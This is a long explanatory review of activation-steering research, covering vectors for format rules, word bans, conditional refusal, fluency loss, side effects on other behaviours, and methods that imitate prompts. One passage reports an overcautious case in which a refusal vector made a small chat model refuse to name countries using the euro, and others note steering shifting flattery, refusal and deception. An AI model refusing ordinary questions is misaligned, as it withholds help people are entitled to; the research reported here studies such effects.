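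For format rules, the researchers used the target-value edit, setting t to the average component in prompts that contain the rule. Without a written rule, the models complied about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. With a written rule and no steering, they complied between 60% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. Adding steering to the written rule noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models, but only the gain in Phi-3 was statistically significant. For six of the 12 format rules, steering Gemma 2 9B with the rule written out did not improve its validation score at any layer, so the researchers left the model unsteered for those.

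Steering for length worked more smoothly. They built a vector for conciseness from requests such as "The answer should be brief". As they raised its strength, Phi-3's film plot shrank from 324 words to 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. When the prompt set a maximum of one to five sentences, the vector also produced significant gains at all five limits.

They tested word constraints only on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B. Their first attempt at a ban used the same method, with instructions such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer". They multiplied each vector by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it promoted. Many of the vectors promoted the forbidden word. The vector for a ban on "fish" promoted "fish", and the one for "congress" promoted "Congress". Others promoted different words, such as "youth" and "children" for "adult", and "instead" for "hypothesis".

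The result fits the evidence that naming a word primes it, because the difference between a prompt with the ban and one without it includes both the word and the prohibition. But it doesn't mean the written ban would backfire. When the ban is in the prompt, the model can attend to "does not appear" at every step of the reply, whereas the vector captures activations from only one layer at one position.

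Stolfo and colleagues therefore built a vector for the opposite request, "please include the word w", and subtracted it. They built each word's vector from 20 requests, often on subjects unrelated to the word. In validation, subtracting these inclusion vectors gave higher adherence than adding exclusion vectors did, and better balanced adherence against repetitive text.

The final test had 117 prompts, each with one forbidden word, and the models answered each one with and without the written ban. The paper shows adherence in a bar chart without exact percentages.

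| Condition | Phi-3 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No written ban, steering added | Significant gain | Significant gain |
| Written ban, steering added | Gain not significant | Significant gain |

In one example, a user asked Phi-3 about the steps for documenting something in a business program and banned the word "step". Without steering, the reply still included "By following these steps". Steering changed this to "By following this comprehensive guide". The user's question contained "steps", which made the model more likely to use the forbidden word.

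Stolfo and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4o write up to five yes-or-no questions about each request, such as whether an essay was grammatical and covered the right background, and then answer them for each reply. The score is the share of "yes" answers. For Phi-3's word rules, the largest drop was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the model was steered to include a word without a written instruction. Steering to exclude a word lowered the score less, whether or not the prompt contained the ban. The score combines fluency with how fully the reply answers the request, so it doesn't measure either one separately.

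The loss in quality is this small only with careful tuning. The researchers searched over layers and strengths using 276 validation questions, each paired with a word likely to appear in the answer. They rejected any setting that produced even one reply with very low perplexity, which usually means repetition. When they raised the strength further on Phi-3, more replies obeyed the ban but quality gradually fell. The quality scores come from Phi-3, where adding steering to a written ban had no significant benefit. For Gemma 2 2B, where it did, the paper reports no quality scores for word rules.

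### Steering only when a condition holds

The unnecessary edits that subtraction makes to unrelated text suggest an obvious remedy, which is to steer only when the text calls for it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors. A behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, and a condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as requests for hate speech. At a chosen layer, the software measures how closely the activation lines up with c and compares the result with a threshold θ:

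h′ = h + g·αv, where g = 1 if the similarity of h and c is above θ, and 0 otherwise

In the two-number example, let both vectors be (1, 0), with a strength of −5 and a threshold of 0.5. The activation (3, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the condition vector, so it becomes (−2, 1) as before. The activation (0, 1) has a similarity of 0, so it stays unchanged. With the condition, steering no longer disturbs text without the concept, but it still overshoots on the first activation.

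Lee and colleagues used the method to make models refuse, with rules such as "if input is about hate speech or adult content, then refuse". When they added a refusal vector to every prompt, the chat model Qwen 1.5 1.8B refused even to name two countries that use the euro. When they added it only to prompts that met the condition, the model answered that question, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country. It still refused to write a story that romanticised suicide. A rule can also make a legal chatbot refuse everything except questions about legal advice.

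The method takes a lot of preparation. The refusal vector came from 10,000 contrasting pairs, made by combining each of 100 requests with 100 typical openings for refusing or complying. The condition vector for harmful requests came from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. A search then found the best layer and threshold. Even so, most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

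Conditional steering could in principle express a rule such as "avoid this name unless the user brings it up", which a fixed logit bias can't. But the condition is a classifier, and it can be wrong. If it misses a prompt, nothing enforces the ban. If it fires on a harmless request, the model refuses, and the error persists because the edit stays on for the rest of the reply. Refusal is also a blunt way to ban a topic, since a company that doesn't want its chatbot to discuss a competitor would usually prefer an answer that leaves the competitor out.

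Later methods use the condition to do more than switch steering on or off. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), the model judges whether arguments are valid, and the steering strength is negative when its activations indicate a valid argument and positive otherwise. One version raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a small Llama model. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, vary the strength during generation because too much emphasis on an instruction can make the answer worse. *GAPS* (2026) makes a separate decision for each neuron at each step, so most of the activation can stay unchanged if only a few neurons need steering.

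### Rules that don't fit a vector

A prompt can state a new rule in one sentence, but steering needs a new vector for each rule, which takes example prompts and usually a search for the right layer and strength. Word bans are among the easier cases, since 20 requests were enough for each word. A company with 50 forbidden names would still need to create 50 vectors and apply them together. Stolfo and colleagues steered for only two rules at once, such as lower-case text and a forbidden word. This improved adherence to both, but they added the vectors at different layers because earlier work had mostly failed to merge several into one.

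The vectors are also specific to a model, although those from the chat versions of Gemma 2 worked on the base versions of the same size, which were not trained to follow instructions. Stolfo and colleagues left transfer between models of different sizes or designs to future work, so a developer who upgrades to a new model will probably have to rebuild the vectors.

Rules that contain a variable are harder to enforce with steering. One IFEval rule requires the reply to end with a particular sentence, which differs from prompt to prompt. Averaging over many such prompts keeps what they have in common and discards the specific sentence, so the vector doesn't encode which sentence to write. Similarly, the conciseness vector shortens replies but doesn't set the number of sentences. For exact lengths, the researchers built a separate vector for each number from one to five and used it alongside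 the written instruction, which significantly improved adherence for four of the five. Building a vector for every possible length would be impractical.

All the edits in the table also assume that the concept lies along one direction. Klerings and colleagues found that the past, present and future tenses each have their own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Pushing a model away from the past tense therefore doesn't determine which of the other two it will use. A single direction may fit banned topics even less well, because a topic such as medical advice covers dosages, diagnoses and much else.

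Suppose a topic has two parts, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), and the examples contain equal amounts of each. The difference-in-means direction is then about (0.71, 0.71). If a text contains only the first part and has an activation of (3, 0), ablating this direction changes the activation to (1.5, −1.5). Half of the forbidden content remains, and the activation now includes a negative amount of the second part, which the text never contained. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* groups the example activations into clusters and uses them to build a different vector for each input. This can represent a varied topic better than a single average, but only if the examples cover the parts of the topic that users will ask about.

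## What activation steering costs in fluency and ability

Raising the steering strength usually makes the model's output worse. The writing may become less fluent, the reply may drift from the request, or the model may get worse at tasks such as arithmetic. Researchers often combine these three problems into a single score, but they don't always occur together, and reducing one may not reduce the others.

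### Why strong steering damages text

Suppose an activation has length 10 and no component along the steering direction. Adding 5 in that direction increases its length to 11.2. Adding 20 increases it to 22.4, and most of the result is then the steering vector. The original content, including what the user asked, still has length 10. But most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward block, so the next block receives that content at only 45% of its usual size (10/22.4).

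Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, argue that most of the damage occurs because such activations are outside the range the later layers were trained on. They gave a model pairs of answers to the same question, A with the concept and B without it, and calculated two quantities from their probabilities:

preference = log [P(A) / P(B)]

utility = log [(P(A) + P(B)) / (1 − P(A) − P(B))]

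Suppose A has a probability of 0.3 and B 0.1. Preference is 1.1 and utility is −0.4. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference rises to 2.2 because A is now nine times as likely as B. Utility falls to −2.2 because the model is now much less likely to give either answer. (This measure counts every other answer as a failure, including good ones.)

On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose almost linearly at low steering strengths and then levelled off. Utility was highest with little or no steering and fell as the strength grew in either direction. Fine-tuning some of the weights and scaling up the change gave similar curves, so the trade-off is not unique to activation steering.

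To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues use a factor D for how well the later layers can still read an activation at strength m:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is a strength at which the activation is within its normal range, and L and p control how quickly D falls on either side. Formulas built on D matched the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. This is weaker support than it seems, because the constants are fitted separately for positive and negative strengths and the formulas could match many smooth curves. A good fit also doesn't show how far the activations were from their normal range.

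*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tests this explanation more directly by changing the model's design. The model's later layers keep only the strongest components of a sparse code, so they can discard unusual components that steering introduces. As steering strength rose, its fluency fell more slowly than an ordinary model's, and its best concept score was higher (about 0.23 against 0.18). These results fit the explanation, but the design only helps someone who is training a new model.

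The damage also builds up when a method steers at every token, because later positions attend to activations that steering has already changed. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how activations can drift in length or direction as the edits accumulate, which leads to repetition and higher perplexity. A steering strength that is safe for a one-token answer can therefore ruin a long reply, as Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Distribution Steering*.

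### Broken text, wrong subject, lost ability

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between losing fluency and losing relevance with a request for a restaurant review. A reply such as "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" is not fluent. A Python script for collecting restaurant data may be well formed, but it doesn't answer the request.

Steering can make a model's replies incoherent while barely changing its scores on some ability tests. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, such as humorous, passionate and sycophantic. A judge model rated the coherence of each reply from 0 to 100. At steering strengths where coherence had already collapsed, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination. Perplexity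 didn't reliably track the collapse, and scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell only after coherence had.

The judge's definition of coherence includes not hallucinating, so the coherence score measures accuracy as well as fluency. A model steered to make things up will lose points even if it writes well.

A multiple-choice answer is usually one letter, so damage from steering has little room to accumulate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering strengths of +1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points, while larger strengths visibly damaged open-ended text. Arithmetic problems that need several lines of working are a harder test, and some steered models fail nearly all of them.

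Izawa and colleagues found that suppressing a persona did less harm than amplifying one. Coherence fell when they pushed suppression too far, but it fell earlier and more steeply when they pushed the model towards an extreme persona. They suggest that suppression moves a model towards its ordinary way of writing, whereas amplification moves it away. Most studies of how steering harms a model test adding a behaviour, so their results may overstate the harm of banning one.

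### Fifty behaviours compared

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how much steering degrades replies for different behaviours. They built difference-in-means vectors for 50 behaviours and added them at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, at strengths from 1 to 20. Each vector came from 200 examples, made by pairing each of 20 questions with five prompts for the behaviour and five against it. GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, coherence and relevance.

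As steering strength increased, the behaviour scores rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, because an incoherent reply doesn't express a personality. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. A few behaviours, mostly formatting habits, kept improving with stronger steering.

The table compares average behaviour scores with those of the same model when a prompt asked for the behaviour.

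| Type of behaviour | Example | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar characters | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering works for dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The low score for public figures supports this. The ranking of the other types is less certain, because elsewhere they report that familiar characters and style cues peaked highest and personality traits peaked lower. In formatting tests, steering produced double spacing well but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

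Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that no developer would choose, and they don't show how much relevance and coherence drop at the best setting. The researchers also steered every behaviour at the same layer, which probably suits some behaviours better than others.

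Vectors that more widely separated examples with a behaviour from those without it did not tend to work better. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and the behaviour score was −0.045 (p = 0.756), so separation explained about 0.2% of the variation. A developer therefore can't yet tell from wide separation alone that a vector will work. The paper describes separation inconsistently, in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the examples express the behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) considers finer measures, such as how closely individual examples align with the vector and how large the average difference is compared with the spread within each group.

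Building the steering vector from more examples helped. The behaviour score peaked at a low steering strength with a small set, while a larger set allowed stronger steering before the model's text collapsed, probably because averaging over more examples removes irrelevant differences from the vector.

### Setting the strength for each activation

Since no constant strength suits every activation, Vogels and colleagues propose In-Distribution Steering, which calculates a separate strength for every layer and token:

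1. Collect activations from prompts where the model shows the desired behaviour and from prompts where it doesn't.
2. Reduce them to the few directions that account for 40% of their variation.
3. Measure how far an activation is from the group with the behaviour, counting a given distance as larger in directions where that group varies little.
4. Set a limit that includes 95% of the group.
5. Push each new activation as far along the steering vector as possible without passing the limit.

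If no strength brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the one that gets closest. It steers only at layers where the vector separates the two groups well.

Vogels and colleagues tested six models on three open-ended tasks. They compared their method with constant strengths of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, an earlier method that adjusts the strength using a linear classifier. The score is the share of unsuccessful replies that steering corrects, or minus the share of successful ones it spoils if steering makes things worse overall. These averages are calculated from the results for each model:

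| Method | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Constant strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Constant strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

The new method greatly increased control and raised perplexity only slightly. However, the comparison favours the new method because the researchers didn't tune the constant strength for each behaviour, as developers normally would. They also measured text quality only with perplexity, which missed many collapses in the experiments by Izawa and colleagues.

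A steering strength that keeps text fluent for one behaviour can make it less fluent for another. On Gemma 2 2B, MERA's average strength was 0.28 on two tasks, but perplexity was 3.9 on the task about preferring immediate rewards and 18.1 on the one about refusal.

### Steering only the prompt

A second fix keeps the steering effect from accumulating. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* introduces vectors that are applied to only a few prompt tokens, typically the first two and the last two. The model then writes its reply without further edits, but the concept can still influence each new token through attention to the changed positions.

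The researchers trained these vectors to add concepts and scored them on *AxBench*. Their overall score on Gemma 2 2B was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for vectors trained the same way but applied at every token. The corresponding scores were 0.91 and 0.89 on Gemma 2 9B, and 1.10 and 0.98 on Qwen 2.5 32B.

The benefit for general ability was much larger. The next table shows accuracy on short versions of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU, with the steering left on.

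| Model | Maths, no steering (%) | Maths, every token (%) | Maths, four prompt tokens (%) | MMLU, no steering (%) | MMLU, every token (%) | MMLU, four prompt tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0 | 5.6 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 51.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0 | 4.2 | 66.8 | 74.0 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 97.0 | 6.9 | 79.2 | 74.0 | 39.2 | 59.2 |

Steering at every token nearly eliminated the models' ability to solve the maths problems. Steering four prompt tokens preserved most of it but lowered accuracy by 18 to 29 percentage points. Part of this loss comes from having to work an unrelated concept into the solution, since a plain instruction to include the concept also lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points. None of these figures measure how much accuracy would fall from keeping a concept out of a solution where it was unlikely to appear anyway.

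Both the position and the number of edited tokens matter. Gemma 2 9B expressed the concept most strongly when the researchers steered every prompt token, with a concept score of 1.41 compared with 1.14 for four tokens. But the overall score was lower, at 0.71 compared with 0.92, so the rest of the reply got worse.

Steering so few tokens can lower the steering score on long prompts. On maths prompts of about 1,000 tokens, switching from steering every token to steering four lowered the overall score from 0.70 to 0.39 for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.75 to 0.58 for Gemma 2 9B, but raised it from 0.90 to 1.08 for the larger Qwen. The method also needs specially trained vectors, since an ordinary difference-in-means vector doesn't simply transfer to this use.

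### Rotating the activation

Adding a steering vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. Some methods instead rotate the activation towards the steering vector and keep its length fixed, on the theory that direction represents the concept and changing the length does needless damage.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this theory in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their results supported the first part of the theory. Classifiers trained to detect sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness did almost as well when every activation had the same length, while classifiers given only the length did little better than guessing.

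The second part did not. Take an activation of length 10 with no component along the steering direction, and steer it to a cosine similarity of 0.7 with that direction:

| Edit | Component along the direction | Everything else | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rotation at fixed length | 7 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotation, then 1.2 times the length | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |
| Addition | 9.8 | 10 | 14 |

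All three edits end at the same angle, but rotation at a fixed length shrinks the rest of the activation. At this angle, fixed-length rotation caused large increases in perplexity and lowered MMLU scores. Letting the activation grow to 1.2 times its original length cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed concept scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Adding the vector, with its strength set for each token to reach the same angle, also did less damage than fixed-length rotation.

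Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. That can't be the whole explanation, because models usually rescale the activation before the next block, which therefore receives nearly the same input in all three cases. Length may matter more because it determines how much each later block's output can change the residual stream. Perplexity here is measured on ordinary Wikipedia text, so it reflects the steered model's general loss of predictive ability, not the fluency of its replies.

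Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, keep the length fixed but change how the rest of the activation moves. With h for the original activation and x for the new one, both scaled to length 1, and d for the steering direction, their method (COAST) finds the x that minimises:

cost = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), with d·x fixed at the chosen value

The matrix Σ comes from activations on ordinary text. It puts a large penalty on changes in directions the model uses heavily and a small one on changes in directions it rarely uses. In-Distribution Steering does the opposite, measuring a movement as larger when it is in a direction where activations vary little. Both methods improved on constant addition in their own tests, so it is unclear which kind of movement does more harm.

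When the two methods were equally successful at changing the targeted behaviour, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain addition did. Most of that gain seems to come from rotation, since COAST was only slightly better than simple rotation. Averaged over all steering strengths, its success rate on four models ranged from 0.7 percentage points below simple rotation's to 2.1 points above, and accuracy differed by at most 0.35 points. Steering slowed generation by 0.9% to 4%.

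Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy fell as their cost measure rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on all six ability tests for one model. But they got these results by varying the steering strength, so any quantity that grows with strength would show a similar correlation.

Rotation can also preserve ability because it steers too weakly. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that rotating activations within a fixed plane left most benchmark scores intact, though Qwen 2.5 3B's scores dropped at some angles. When Nguyen and colleagues tried that method on Gemma 2 9B, the model kept its ability, but steering succeeded less than 10% of the time.

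### Changing the target or the training

Izawa and colleagues traced persona to three attention heads in a single layer. They reduced the damage by editing only those heads and leaving the rest of the residual stream unchanged. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the average humour score attainable at a coherence of 80 or more from 17.8 to 60.7. Steering the three heads gave the best trade-off in 11 of 12 amplification and suppression tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

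The main exception was amplifying harmful personas, where editing the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less and, for Llama, also gave the better trade-off. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers. These heads control style, so there is no reason to expect editing them to enforce a ban on a word or topic.

Xu and colleagues instead changed how the vector is trained. Their method, SPLIT, trains it to keep both answers in a pair likely, with a penalty whenever the answer with the concept doesn't lead by a set margin. On ten *AxBench* concepts, SPLIT's overall score on Gemma 2 9B was 1.65, compared with 1.56 for the training method of Wu, Yu and colleagues and 1.06 for a difference-in-means vector. On Qwen 2.5 7B, SPLIT beat the other training method by only 0.01.

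No two of these repairs faced quite the same tests:

| Repair | Fluency | Relevance to the request | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | Perplexity only | No | No |
| Four prompt tokens | Judge, in a combined score | Judge, in a combined score | Maths and MMLU |
| Rotation with a longer activation | Perplexity of ordinary text | No | MMLU |
| COAST | Perplexity only | No | Six short benchmarks |
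| Three attention heads | Coherence judge and perplexity | Only indirectly, through IFEval | MMLU |
| SPLIT | Judge, in a combined score | Judge, in a combined score | No |

The repairs that rely on perplexity could produce fluent replies to the wrong question without their tests detecting it. This is a serious gap in the tests, because Bas and Novak found that relevance fell to about the same level as coherence.

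### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can change a reply in unintended ways even when the reply is fluent, relevant and correct. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 67 behaviours, including conciseness, initiative and recognising harmful intent, and measured how steering each one affected the other 66. They first found the range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate, and stayed within it. On three models, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for.

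Those vectors also significantly changed 33% to 50% of the other behaviours, or about 22 to 33 each. The typical significant change was a modest 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. On Gemma 3 4B, steering for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering for recognising harmful intent affected 9.

One pattern explained about 64% of the variation in these effects. Many vectors made replies more elaborate or more terse, whatever behaviour they were meant to change. Steering a chatbot to avoid forbidden content might therefore also make it less thorough, and testing only for that content would not reveal this.

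Developers sometimes check for side effects by comparing vectors, assuming that vectors pointing in similar directions have similar effects. The best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of the two traits is steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used, so it can't predict these opposite effects.

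A steering vector's similarity to the direction for refusal did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusals, so low similarity is no evidence that a vector leaves safety behaviour unchanged. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) also found that steering one safety-related behaviour often changed others. Social behaviours such as flattery were the most affected, and steering against hallucination shifted political views in different directions in different models. These side effects occurred even though the researchers had discarded settings that substantially changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions.

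Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a push would travel through the later layers, using only text from the unsteered model. For the larger side effects that the method flagged, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. These predictions can help decide which behaviours to test first, but about a quarter were wrong, so they can't replace testing the steered model.

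## Whether a prompt and an activation edit can do the same thing

A written instruction changes activations, as steering does. The model attends to the instruction while writing, so the residual stream at each token of the reply differs from what it would have been without it. If steering could copy those differences exactly, it would have the same effect as the instruction, including any loss of text quality.

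### Any prompt can be written as an edit

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, show how to calculate the differences. Take a reply that the model wrote with the instruction in its prompt. Run the model over that reply twice, once with the instruction and once without, and record the activation h at each token i:

Δ_i = h_i (with the instruction) − h_i (without it)

By definition, adding Δ_i to the activation without the instruction gives the activation with it. Any prompt can therefore be written as an activation edit, whether it requests something or bans it. This edit is not useful for controlling a model, because calculating Δ_i requires the instruction, and the edit differs for every token, layer and reply.

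Ordinary steering replaces all these edits with one vector at one strength. This loses nothing at a given layer if the edits have the same direction and size. Suppose the edits at three successive tokens are (3, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0). They share a direction, but their average, (1.1, 0), is much too small for the first token and much too large for the other two.

When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The strong changes came at sentence markers and at points where the reply could become more or less sycophantic. They found similar unevenness with other traits and models. In some layers, the instruction added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the user's question.

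Even if steering perfectly reproduces a prompt's effect at one layer, later layers lack the instruction itself, which they could still attend to in a prompted run.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte's method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps a single direction z at each layer but lets the strength vary from token to token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here α is the overall steering strength, and w, b and z are learned during training. The size of the edit also depends on the activation h, and the method makes no edit where w·h + b is negative.

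To train PSR on a trait, the researchers collected replies that the model wrote under an instruction and kept those that a judge model rated as coherent and as showing the trait. Training then brought the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. A second version of the training only made the reply more probable, regardless of the activations. PSR could outperform the prompt because it learned only from the prompt's successful replies.

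The first test covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Because stronger steering makes replies less coherent, the researchers compared every method at the average coherence that prompting reached. The table shows how strongly the replies expressed the traits, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers trained all the vectors except difference-in-means to match the prompted activations.

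| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, every layer, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Applying PSR at every layer beat the prompt on all three models. Varying the strength helped a good deal when steering one layer but made little difference when steering all of them. Most of the improvement over an ordinary steering vector therefore came from training and from steering at every layer, rather than from the uneven strength that motivated the method.

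One reason may be that the model partly corrects a crude edit. The researchers measured how far each method's activations were from the prompted ones, on a scale where 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the one-layer methods scored above 1 at the layer they edited, meaning the edit moved the activations further from the prompted ones, but below 1 in later layers. PSR at every layer did much better. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompt's than those produced by other instructions for the same trait.

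On *AxBench*, which tests whether a method can work a concept into replies, PSR at every layer scored 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.871 and 0.731. The gain came entirely from the concept rating. Compared with prompting, PSR raised that rating from 1.055 to 1.202 on the 9B model but lowered relevance from 1.858 to 1.743 and fluency from 1.132 to 1.096. On the 2B model, relevance fell from 1.760 to 1.427. PSR also had the advantage of training on replies written by a stronger model.

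### Format instructions, and what prompting costs

PSR did less well on format instructions, such as answering in JSON or in capital letters. Heyman and Vandeputte used the same IFEval rules and four models as Stolfo and colleagues, and added a judge's coherence rating from 0 to 100. Each cell shows adherence (%) followed by coherence. The PSR columns use the version trained only to make the right reply more probable, which usually worked better on these rules.

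| Model | No instruction, no steering | Instruction | PSR, one layer | PSR, every layer | Instruction and one-layer PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 / 92.4 | 72.5 / 84.6 | 62.8 / 89.1 | 69.0 / 85.4 | 89.8 / 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 / 94.3 | 66.8 / 88.6 | 54.9 / 89.5 | 68.7 / 90.6 | 83.2 / 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 / 90.5 | 61.8 / 81.5 | 62.7 / 87.6 | 61.1 / 84.1 | 85.5 / 75.5 |
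| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 / 96.6 | 85.7 / 94.8 | 66.1 / 95.5 | 71.9 / 82.3 | 93.1 / 94.6 |

The better version of PSR slightly beat the instruction on Gemma 2 2B and Mistral, fell slightly short on Phi-3 and fell far short on Gemma 2 9B. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that one direction per layer can't represent what those instructions do. Five of the 12 kinds also contain a variable, such as how many sections to write, which a fixed vector can't specify. Without those five, PSR at every layer beat the instruction on three of the four models, but on Gemma 2 9B it scored 78.1% and the instruction scored 85.4%.

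The instruction lowered coherence on every model, by 1.8 points on Gemma 2 9B and by 5.7 to 9 points on the other models. On Mistral, one-layer PSR reached about the same adherence as the instruction, but its coherence was 6 points higher. Combining the two raised adherence well above either alone but lowered coherence a little further.

Some of the loss may come from the formats. The judge rates how clearly the model understood the question, and a reply in JSON or in capitals may look confused even when it is what the user asked for. Methods with higher adherence did tend to have lower coherence. The results also provide little evidence about prohibitions, because only one of the 12 rules, against using commas, is plainly a ban, and the paper doesn't report it separately.

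### Editing a single token

PSR edits activations throughout the reply, whereas an instruction acts only from the prompt. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked whether one edited token could serve the same role as an instruction.

They first proved a theorem about a single attention head. A head's output is the attention-weighted average of the values of the tokens it reads. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, A and B, and an instruction adds a third, P. For simplicity, each value is a single number:

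| Token | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| P | 3 | 6 |

Without P, the output is (4 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 1.2. With P, it is (4 + 2 + 18) / 8 = 3. If we remove P and edit B so that its weight is 4 (the sum of the weights of B and P) and its value is 5 (the weighted average of their values), the output is (4 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 8 = 3 again. The edited B therefore contributes the same amount to the output as the original B and P together.

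The theorem shows that such an edit exists whenever some change to B's activation alters its weight without altering its value. A similar result covers longer instructions and edits to several tokens.

Both results assume that everything else stays fixed, including the activations of the attending token and the other tokens. In a real model, an edit at one layer changes what the next layers receive, so matching one head at one layer doesn't mean matching the whole forward pass. The edit is also tailored to one attending token. For other tokens the match may be only approximate, with an error that grows at most in proportion to how far they fall outside a certain set. A real layer also has many heads, and one edit may not suit all of them. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge these limits and don't claim that the two methods are equivalent.

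The proof also leaves out positional encoding and normalisation. In OLMo 3 7B, which has both, the measured mismatch was very small for the token the edit was fitted to and grew as the attending token changed. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or edited tokens, so a long instruction is harder to copy with an edit than a short one.

### Prefix Steering on four models

The theorem mainly motivated an experiment. Prefix Steering adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. Zhu and Zhu tested it on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and on OLMo 3 7B and 32B, using both plain addition and COAST, the rotation method of Nguyen and colleagues. Three of the five tasks were about content: refusing harmful requests, being positive and being polite. The other two were about how to write the final answer to a mathematics problem.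 They measured the side effects of steering as lost accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or on the mathematics problems themselves.

Editing one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering throughout the reply gave, with less loss of accuracy. Editing five tokens generally gave more control than editing one, but lost more accuracy. The paper presents these results in charts without exact figures. It is a little surprising that ordinary vectors worked, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* had to train special ones to steer from a few prompt tokens. That may be because it had to work an arbitrary concept into the reply, which may be harder than making a model polite.

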